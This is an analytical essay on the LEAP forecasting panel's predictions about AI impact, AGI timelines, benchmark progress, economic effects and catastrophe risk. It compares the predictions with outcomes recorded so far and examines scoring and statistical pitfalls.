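LEAP's first matched comparison avoids this problem. In Waves 1 and 8, members forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Each member divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A member who gives levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5.

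| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster rows cover the 264 people who completed both waves. The level names give a rough sense of what the changes mean, since a technology of the century is ten times rarer than a technology of the decade. On that reading, the experts moved from expecting a technology that comes along every 72 years to one that comes along every 115. The superforecasters moved from 32 years to 78, and the public from 15 to 18.

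Most forecasts changed little between the two waves, with 74% of participants staying within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by more than one. FRI's summary doesn't make clear whether these shares include the public. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. The average change for about 200 experts would then have a standard error of about 0.06, so a rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

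Chance affects individual forecasts more than the panel's overall results. Someone who drops from 8.5 to 7.3 may have learned something, or may have thought about a vague question differently on another day. People whose first answers are unusually high or low also tend to give more ordinary ones the second time. Before describing members as converts or sceptics, researchers would need to know how much answers vary when people answer the same question again after a week or two.

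Experts and superforecasters may have followed the news more closely than the public did, or given it more weight. That explains the rise better than panel membership does. Answering questions about AI every month may lead people to see it as more important, but members of the public answered LEAP's surveys too, and their average hardly moved.

The superforecasters raised their forecasts more than the experts did, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. They may have learned from events or from the experts' published forecasts. Panel members' written explanations might help distinguish the two, because someone persuaded by a new result is likely to mention it.

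### When the panel expects AGI

In Wave 8, FRI also asked for a date for AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

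Members gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, if it happened at all. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% probability, but a median year of 2047.

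In its heading for this result, FRI gives the median forecast as AGI "by 2050" but omits the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

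A footnote in FRI's summary words the definition differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than nine in ten professionals but worse than the best would meet the main definition but not this one. Like the question about the three scenarios for 2030, this question also depends on a vote, so some members may have allowed for a delay between AGI arriving and a majority of experts agreeing that it has.

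The two surveys had different respondents forecasting different events, so the results don't show that experts have become more cautious since AI Impacts reported 2047. This is true even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. Only a repeat of the Wave 8 question will show whether LEAP's members are changing their AGI dates.

The heads of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years. None of them was using LEAP's definition, but the panel's 20% chance by 2039 is still far from any of these views.

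Some experts expected slower change because of how AI would be adopted. One argued that if AI speeds up most of the economy, the parts it can't speed up become more costly bottlenecks. That is a good reason to expect a delay between capable systems and large economic effects, but a weak one to expect AGI late, because FRI's definition requires only that the system exists, is on sale and is cheap enough. Other experts doubted the people making forecasts, citing Elon Musk's record on self-driving cars and Amodei's prediction about how soon AI would write most code. Murphy and colleagues add that company leaders have financial reasons to sound optimistic.

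### Whether the revisions are large enough

Across all the experts in each wave, the average probability that AI's impact will reach at least level 9 rose from 32% in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8. This small rise suggests that the new evidence seemed weak to them. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, moving from 32% to 35% requires evidence that is about 1.14 times as likely if AI is heading for level 9 or above as it is otherwise. Evidence that was twice as likely would have raised the forecast to 48%.

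So the experts as a group treated nine months of AI news as weak evidence either way on this question. They could have been right. A member who already expected AI models to improve rapidly learned little about 2040 when they did. The level of impact also depends on regulation, costs and what people choose to do with the technology, and better models are only indirect evidence about those.

How much a forecast should change depends on how surprised the forecaster was, and LEAP can measure each member's surprise. Suppose two members both gave AI a 30% chance of reaching level 9, but one expected this year's benchmark results and the other expected much lower scores. The second member has more reason to revise. Unlike a survey that recruits new respondents each time, LEAP lets FRI check whether members whose near-term forecasts proved too low raised their long-run forecasts more than other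 members did. If they didn't, either they saw no connection between the near-term results and the long run, or they failed to learn from their mistakes. Their written explanations should help show which.

Repeated revisions provide more evidence about whether forecasters update enough. Anyone who expects to raise a forecast next year should raise it now, so a good forecaster's past revisions should give no clue to the direction of the next one. If LEAP's experts bring their AGI date forward in 2027, 2028 and 2029, they probably moved too little in the earlier years. Three revisions in the same direction could still be luck, since three fair coin tosses all match a quarter of the time. Nobody can yet apply this test to the impact question because there are only two waves to compare.

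Comparing forecasts with outcomes would be the most direct check on the quality of members' revisions, but FRI will not resolve the impact question, so it will have to judge them mainly on other questions. Forecasts in the same wave can also rest on different information. On 8 May 2026, three days before Wave 8 closed, METR published a result for Anthropic's Mythos model that was close to the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. Members who had answered in April could not take it into account.

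### Agreeing about AI and disagreeing about the economy

LEAP's question on white-collar jobs did not cover how much of the change AI would cause. Several of the same researchers try to isolate AI's effect on the economy in a companion study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop, and then again assuming that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid.

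The three scenarios closely resemble LEAP's, and an appendix compares the two projects. Karger and colleagues asked people for their own probability of each scenario, whereas LEAP asked them to predict the panel's votes. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, leaving 38.6% for slow progress. The economists may be more sceptical than LEAP's experts, but their figure can't be compared directly with the 28% of votes that LEAP's average expert predicted for "slow".

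The median respondent in each of the five groups forecast annual GDP growth of 2.5%, while government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 1.7% to 2.0%. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. These are large changes, but the economy has seen comparable growth and inequality before. Economists in the survey cited slow adoption and past technologies as reasons not to expect more.

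As in LEAP, differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. This supports the earlier finding, but the evidence is not fully independent because FRI recruited both samples from similar kinds of lists. The new study had only 27 people from AI companies and 24 policy researchers, so it could easily have missed differences involving those groups.

Its main contribution is to separate two reasons why forecasts of growth differ: economists may disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or about how much it would affect growth. Suppose all economists expect 2% growth without rapid progress. If two of them expect 3.5% with it, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 2.6% and 2.15%. If two others both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 10%, their forecasts are 2.2% and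 3.6%. The second pair's forecasts are further apart, even though they agree about the pace of AI.

Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, rather than how soon such AI would arrive. Benchmark results over the next few years can show who was right about the pace of AI progress, but two economists could forecast all of those results correctly and still disagree about growth in 2050.

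## Checking the first forecasts that have come due

FRI does not appear to have published an accuracy report on LEAP yet, so checking the panel means comparing its median forecasts with outcomes that others have recorded. The fullest attempt is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025. Todd scored five of his own formal forecasts and gave some of the groups' forecasts for comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives more precise outcomes for the end of 2025.

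| Question | Asked | Median forecast | Outcome so far | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% | Too low |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
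| US work hours that generative AI assists, end of 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% | Too low |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Public too low, others still open |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Not stated | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low unless revenue falls |
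| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Not stated | Well below Todd's 23% in every group | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |

### FrontierMath

Only the first of the three FrontierMath dates has passed, and the experts missed by a modest amount. According to Murphy and colleagues, the experts' median 75th-percentile forecast for the end of 2025 was 41.3%, so the outcome of 40.7% fell just inside the typical expert's range. The public's was 35%. LEAP's scoring rule for quantile forecasts would deduct 9.4 points for the experts' three median values on this question and 16.3 points for the public's. Superforecasters gave forecasts similar to the experts'.

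The forecasts for the end of 2027 did far worse. The typical expert gave a one-in-four chance that the best score would pass 70% by then, and it reached 94% 15 months before the deadline. Since the question concerns the highest score any model has achieved, the outcome can't fall unless FRI adjusts it because a model had trained on the problems. The loss for the experts' median values will therefore be at least 51.5 points, and for the public's at least 77.5. For the end of 2030, the experts' loss so far is only about 21 points, because they did expect high scores eventually and were wrong mainly about the timing.

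Members who gave low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, or that companies would run short of good mathematical training data. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Members who gave high forecasts, which turned out to be more accurate, pointed to an older benchmark, MATH, on which the best score had risen from 7% to 72% in two years.

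Even a careful extrapolation would have been too low, though. The best score in April 2025 was 19%, or odds of about one to four that a model solves a given problem. By December the odds had nearly tripled, to about two to three. If they had tripled again over the following eight or nine months, the score would have reached about 67%, well below the actual 94%.

Another group's forecast for the first date was more accurate than LEAP's, even though it was made earlier. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, almost exactly right. They may have understood the technology better, but they also started from a higher score. Their survey cited 24% for OpenAI's o3 model,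 while LEAP's members saw Epoch AI's own measurement of 19% for a different model.

The AI Digest group's forecasts missed in both directions, so its accuracy was not simply a result of being more bullish. It forecast 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and the outcome was 80.9%. It forecast 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the outcome was 82%. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

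### Work, software tasks and revenue

The experts' 2025 forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI was too low, but they may well have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a small play-money market on LEAP's question, lists their forecasts as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. They had worked from the outdated starting value of 2%, so 4% meant that use would double. From the revised starting value of 4.1%, an outcome of 5.7% means growth of about 39%, provided both figures come from the same series.

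This error will carry over into the forecasts for later dates. If use keeps growing at that pace, it will reach 10% to 11% at the end of 2027. The experts' forecast of 8% would again be too low, even though growth would have been slower than the doubling they seemed to expect in the first year.

When Wave 8 opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success on METR's benchmark took people 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Anthropic's Mythos model doubled that before the survey closed. Another 10% increase would exceed the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours, and the forecast period had seven months left after the Mythos result. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

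AI revenue exceeded the forecasts of even people who expected very fast progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, put the leading company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The AI Digest group forecast $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the outcome at $30.4 billion. The survey had again supplied an outdated starting value, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Correcting it would not have closed the gap, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Todd's median forecast for 2026, $225 billion for the leading companies, may be too high.

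### The Millennium Prize question

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. A year earlier, LEAP's median expert had given a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%.

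It looks as if nearly everyone was far too slow. But members were forecasting when the Clay Mathematics Institute would report a solution, and that is a different event from a proof. The rules come up in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP paper. Before the Clay Institute considers a problem solved:

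- a qualifying outlet must publish the solution;
- at least two years must pass after publication;
- mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

A proof from September 2026 can't meet the second condition before September 2028, and Todd notes that formally validating this one could take several years. So the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though OpenAI published the solution more than a year before the deadline. A "yes" for 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028 and prompt action from the institute. In the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, about seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement. A similar wait this time would put the announcement in 2033 or later.

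(There is one loophole. LEAP's criteria require a credible report from the institute that someone has found a solution, and do not mention the prize. If the institute endorsed the proof in 2027 without awarding anything, FRI would have to decide whether that was enough.)

If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the scoring will perversely favor members who didn't foresee the proof. The median expert's 10% will earn a Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect, while a member who foresaw the proof and said 80% will get 0.64. Todd gave 7% for December 2027 and calls the estimate "woefully off", but it would score about 0.005.

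Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because he had read the institute's rules. Other members gave low numbers because they thought current AI could not do creative mathematics. The Brier score doesn't separate forecasters like Mayland, who understood the question, from those who misjudged the technology. FRI has their written explanations, which show the difference. Anyone who later uses LEAP's scores to decide whose views about AI to trust should first read the explanations for this question, or leave the question out.

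The forecasts for 2030 are ambiguous in the same way. One member might have answered 20% because they gave a proof a 20% chance and expected it to be recognized quickly. Another, twice as optimistic about AI, might have answered 20% because they gave a proof by 2028 a 40% chance and thought it would then have a 50% chance of being recognized in time.

Members also disagreed about whether to believe Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press coverage later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave high probabilities treated his statement as strong evidence, and it was the biggest influence on Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company solved the problem 20 months after his statement.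 Hassabis's estimate was slightly early and he was wrong about which company would succeed, but he was much closer than the people who disregarded him.

Two other surveys asked about something similar under different rules.

| Source | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 |
| Metaculus, opened October 2024 | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result | Median December 2035 |
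| LEAP, August–September 2025 | The Clay Institute reports a solution to which AI contributed substantially | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The first figure, which Todd reports, comes from more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It is the worst miss of the three. The event came 21 months after the survey, about 28 years before the median date, and no institute's procedures explain the error. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 forecasters, and its requirement that AI work independently is stricter than LEAP's.

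A straight line between LEAP's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037, so LEAP's experts expected formal recognition about 17 years before the AI Impacts respondents expected a solution. The two groups overlap in profession, but LEAP's experts answered eight or nine months later, after AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they may have had better evidence.

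### When AI would match superforecasters

ForecastBench is FRI's ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates the rest from databases of things like share prices. The systems answer before the outcomes occur, so no model can have seen them in training. In Wave 5, FRI asked when an AI system would beat the benchmark's superforecasters. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

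FRI's blog post on the results called superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment objected that many of them had predicted an early win for AI because they thought the test was flawed. The superforecasters answered only once, in 2024, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty to compare their scores with those of AI systems that answered different questions. Many questions depend on data that computers can look up easily. New AI systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

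The objection is mostly right. FRI's post mentioned that people disputed the milestone's significance but left out their reasons, which were in the full report. Someone who expects an AI to pass a weak test in 2028 isn't necessarily bullish about AI. Good Judgment does have an interest here, since it sells superforecasters' forecasts.

When Good Judgment wrote, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by a wide margin. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time a system had done so. On database questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in early results.

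"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as unfavourable to it would appear 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These systems may be somewhat less accurate than superforecasters without the difference being statistically significant. The comparison also relies on extrapolating from 2024, which FRI says becomes less reliable with time. The added uncertainty makes any real difference between an AI system and a superforecaster harder to detect.

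Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the complaint about the old baseline and added that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, whereas in 2024 they had worked largely alone. It also pointed out that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. Its most important point is that a system could copy the market, because ForecastBench can show it the current price. FRI had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

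*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they were given. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price on market questions. None had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. (With 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 26 would pass by luck.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but a program that repeated the price would have ranked about as high as either, so their order on market questions is weak evidence of which has better judgement.

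Good Judgment also cites a case in which superforecasters did beat the market. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, they were certain of an interest rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s (percent). The Fed cut rates, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 worse, so it would take many such cases to show a real advantage.

Evidence from Metaculus favours human forecasters over AI systems, though much of it is old. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in four consecutive quarterly contests up to mid-2025, three times by a statistically significant margin, and still led individual systems in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, estimated that the best systems would score about 31 on Metaculus' scale, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and predicted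 that AI would match them in about six months.

LEAP's question is still open because parity doesn't count as a win. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should give a fairer comparison, though Good Judgment says the same problem will recur unless FRI changes the design. If an AI system does win in 2027, all three groups will have forecast too late a date. Superforecasters will have been the closest, some of them partly because they distrusted the test.

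### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The general point about underestimation is well supported, but the ranking of the groups is less so.

On the questions where LEAP's medians are available, superforecasters were not clearly behind experts. The two groups agreed on FrontierMath, and superforecasters gave a slightly higher forecast for METR's benchmark and an earlier date for ForecastBench. The public did rank last on FrontierMath and METR's benchmark. Todd's ranking of superforecasters better fits the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than others did.

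Company leaders are hard to score because they did not answer LEAP's questions or attach probabilities to most of their predictions, and people remember the striking ones. Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. If delays grow in proportion, something they expected in two years could take six years, which is roughly the difference between the leaders' dates for human-level AI and those of many moderate forecasters.

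Todd also took part in the debate he is judging. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also chose which forecasts to examine, and LEAP asked 18 questions in its first three waves alone. He does include his own failures, and says that he too usually expected slower progress than occurred.

One of those failures is probably smaller than he thinks. He writes that he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and calls this more bullish than most. But LEAP asked about 1 January 2026, and then about 2028 and 2031. For 1 January 2026, 32% was just above the experts' median of 31%, as he says. For the end of 2026, it would have been unusually pessimistic, because the experts' median for a year later was 55%. If he has misremembered the date, he missed by about nine points rather than more than 60. His date for LiveCodeBench Pro may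 also be wrong.

### What happened to the economy

Todd and most other forecasters, including those who were wrong about mathematics and software, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. Todd reports no such effect so far.

Correctly predicting a quiet 2026 does little to show who understands the economics of AI, because nearly everyone shared that forecast. Someone who thinks AI will never matter much and someone who expects it to transform the economy in the 2030s could both have made it. Todd thought AGI might arrive by 2030 and still wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

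LEAP has hardly begun to test these expectations. Its question about jobs first comes due in January 2028. Revenue and AI use during working hours are measures somewhere between capability and economic effect. Revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, but use at work may have grown more slowly than they expected.

### One surprise and many misses

A long list of forecasts that were all too low is overwhelming evidence of bias only if the errors were independent. Todd explains that his were not. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier trend, so he often chose a number halfway between the two.

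A forecaster might give even odds to a faster and a slower trend, and answer five questions with values between the two. If the faster trend continues, all five forecasts will be too low, and if it doesn't, all five will be too high. Five independent errors would all fall on the same side by chance only one time in 16, but this forecaster's errors are certain to. That result shows only which trend continued, and the forecaster may still have judged the odds well. The table of results already shows this correlation between questions, which limits how much LEAP can learn from its scores.

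Todd says a second mistake also affected several forecasts. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as two points of progress, but on a steady exponential trend it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

Misses in separate periods are stronger evidence of bias than many misses in one period. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and LEAP's forecasters also underestimated it three years later, even though they could have learned from the first error. Two periods are not many, but a third miss in the same direction would be hard to attribute to bad luck.

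In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Those who expected them later did very slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

The questions with known answers are also a skewed sample. When a question concerns a record, such as the best benchmark score by 2030, a forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as the record passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts for 2030, of which five will prove too low and five too high. In 2026 an observer might already be able to identify three of the low ones but none of the high ones, so the panel would look biased towards caution even though its errors were evenly split.

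Questions about benchmarks also resolve sooner than others because benchmark developers publish results within days of a new model's release, and AI companies work hard to raise those scores. Statistics on employment, electricity and drug sales take longer, and they depend on power stations, regulators and clinical trials as well as on AI. Some measures are discontinued before anyone can score the forecasts. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI dropped the category during the year.

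Several of LEAP's longer-term questions come due around the end of 2027, and the groups disagree on some of them. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips that year, compared with 5% for the median member of the public and 2% for the median superforecaster. Mayland forecast 2.2%, which matches FRI's starting estimate of 0.27% doubled every year. He thinks cities, regulators and car factories will hold the technology back. He also thinks many experts expect driverless cars to spread as quickly as AI improves.

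## What the panel says about catastrophe

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as a five-year period in which more than 10% of the people alive at the start die. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that is more than 820 million deaths. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity over six years.

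The definition gives precise numbers, but read literally, it counts ordinary deaths towards the 10%. About 60 million people die every year, so nearly 4% of those alive today will be dead in five years anyway, and a disaster would need to kill only a little over 6% of humanity to meet the threshold. Few panel members probably noticed this, and the difference is small compared with their disagreements.

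Deciding what counts as caused by AI is harder. A terrorist might use a chatbot to help design a virus, or two countries might go to war over chip factories. Members who expect the same future could give different answers because they classify such cases differently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some members wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial.

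### The experts' medians

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts with no assumption about AI progress, and again assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. The forecasts without an assumption appear in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
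| AI-caused catastrophe, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, no assumption | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

Risk is roughly fivefold higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelvefold higher for 2030. FRI sums up the increase as roughly fivefold, which is right only for the two later dates.

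Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by a factor of five. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of an election. If voters throw out a government because the economy is already doing badly, the economy will tend to be weak after the opposition wins, even though the opposition didn't cause the weakness. Similarly, in a world where AI advances rapidly, companies may be racing and governments may have declined to regulate them, and both could be dangerous in themselves. Faster progress probably does cause some of the increase in risk. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

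The median expert attributes about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk from AI implies a total risk near 7%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. The rapid scenario also leaves 5. So the experts seem to think that rapid progress raises the risk from AI without changing the other risks much. That is a little surprising, because people often predict that advanced AI will help design both vaccines and pathogens, though the two effects might cancel out.

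### Has the gap of 2022 come back?

The best-known medians from FRI's 2022 tournament, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, are for human extinction, a far worse event than the one in Wave 9. Participants also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century. AI experts put it at 12% and superforecasters at 2.1%, according to figures from *The Economist* quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, almost the same threshold as in Wave 9.

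LEAP's experts gave 5%, which falls between the forecasts of those two groups. For catastrophe from any cause by 2100, they gave 10%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave 9% and experts gave 20%.

The lower figures may only reflect who was asked, so they don't show that experts have become less worried. The 2022 experts worked in fields relevant to existential risk, while LEAP's include many economists and computer scientists who have never written about the subject.

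A proper test of whether the gap has reappeared would compare LEAP's own experts and superforecasters, but FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives catastrophe medians only for experts. In Wave 8 the two groups had moved closer together on how much AI will affect society, but they may not have done so on catastrophe.

### A smaller disaster

FRI also asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. On this question, superforecasters gave the highest median probability, 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

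This isn't evidence that superforecasters have also overtaken experts on catastrophe. Someone can be nearly sure that AI will cause a fatal accident and still think it almost impossible for AI to kill 800 million people. In 2022, the experts' median was nearly eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI and just under six times for catastrophe. If that ratio keeps falling as the disaster gets smaller, superforecasters could well give a higher probability than experts for 50 deaths and a lower one for 800 million.

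Both groups thought that if the smaller event happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the 50% by each group's probability that the event happens gives an overall chance by 2035 of about 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

The damage threshold is far higher than the death threshold. For its newer project on automated forecasts, FRI treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million a death. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $110 million, about a thousandth of the $100 billion damage threshold. By comparison, people reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in all of 2025. If the event happens, it will almost certainly qualify through the number of deaths.

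It is much easier to score than a catastrophe. It may happen within a decade, many people would still be alive to score the forecasts, and the forecasts are in a range where Brier scores differ clearly. If it happens, a forecast of 62% scores 0.14 and one of 35% scores 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.38 and 0.12. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, forecasts of 0.3% and 3% will score less than 0.001 apart if no catastrophe occurs, even though one is ten times the other.

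The question could resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end of 2050, as with questions about benchmark records. FRI will also have to decide whether AI drove the event. Members most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted weapons. If patients die because criminals shut down a hospital network with software that an AI system partly wrote, reasonable people will disagree about whether that counts.

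Panel members would also disagree about what a smaller AI disaster means for the risk of catastrophe. Some gave catastrophe a low probability because they expect smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first. If an accident killed 60 people in 2029 and governments responded well, these members might lower their forecasts. Members who saw the same accident as proof that nobody can control the technology would raise theirs.

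### Combining the pace of AI with the danger

A forecast of total risk combines two judgements, one about which scenario will happen and one about how dangerous each scenario is:

total risk = the sum, over all scenarios, of (chance of the scenario × risk within it)

Take an invented case with only two scenarios, in which the risk of catastrophe is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These are the median expert's figures for 2100. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets

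0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4.0%.

If two years of impressive results persuade this person that rapid progress has a 60% chance, the total becomes

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%.

Benchmark results, revenue and most of LEAP's other near-term questions help test the 25% and the 60%, but not the 2% and the 10%. A second forecaster could also give rapid progress a 60% chance but put the risk at 0.1% in the slow scenario and 0.5% in the rapid one, for a total of 0.34%, a twentieth of the first forecaster's. The two could still earn identical scores on every question about AI progress for the rest of the decade.

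A few Wave 9 questions concern how much harm a given pace of AI progress would bring. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If progress is rapid, the experts also see roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The FBI's published annual total can settle the first forecast, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index can settle the second.

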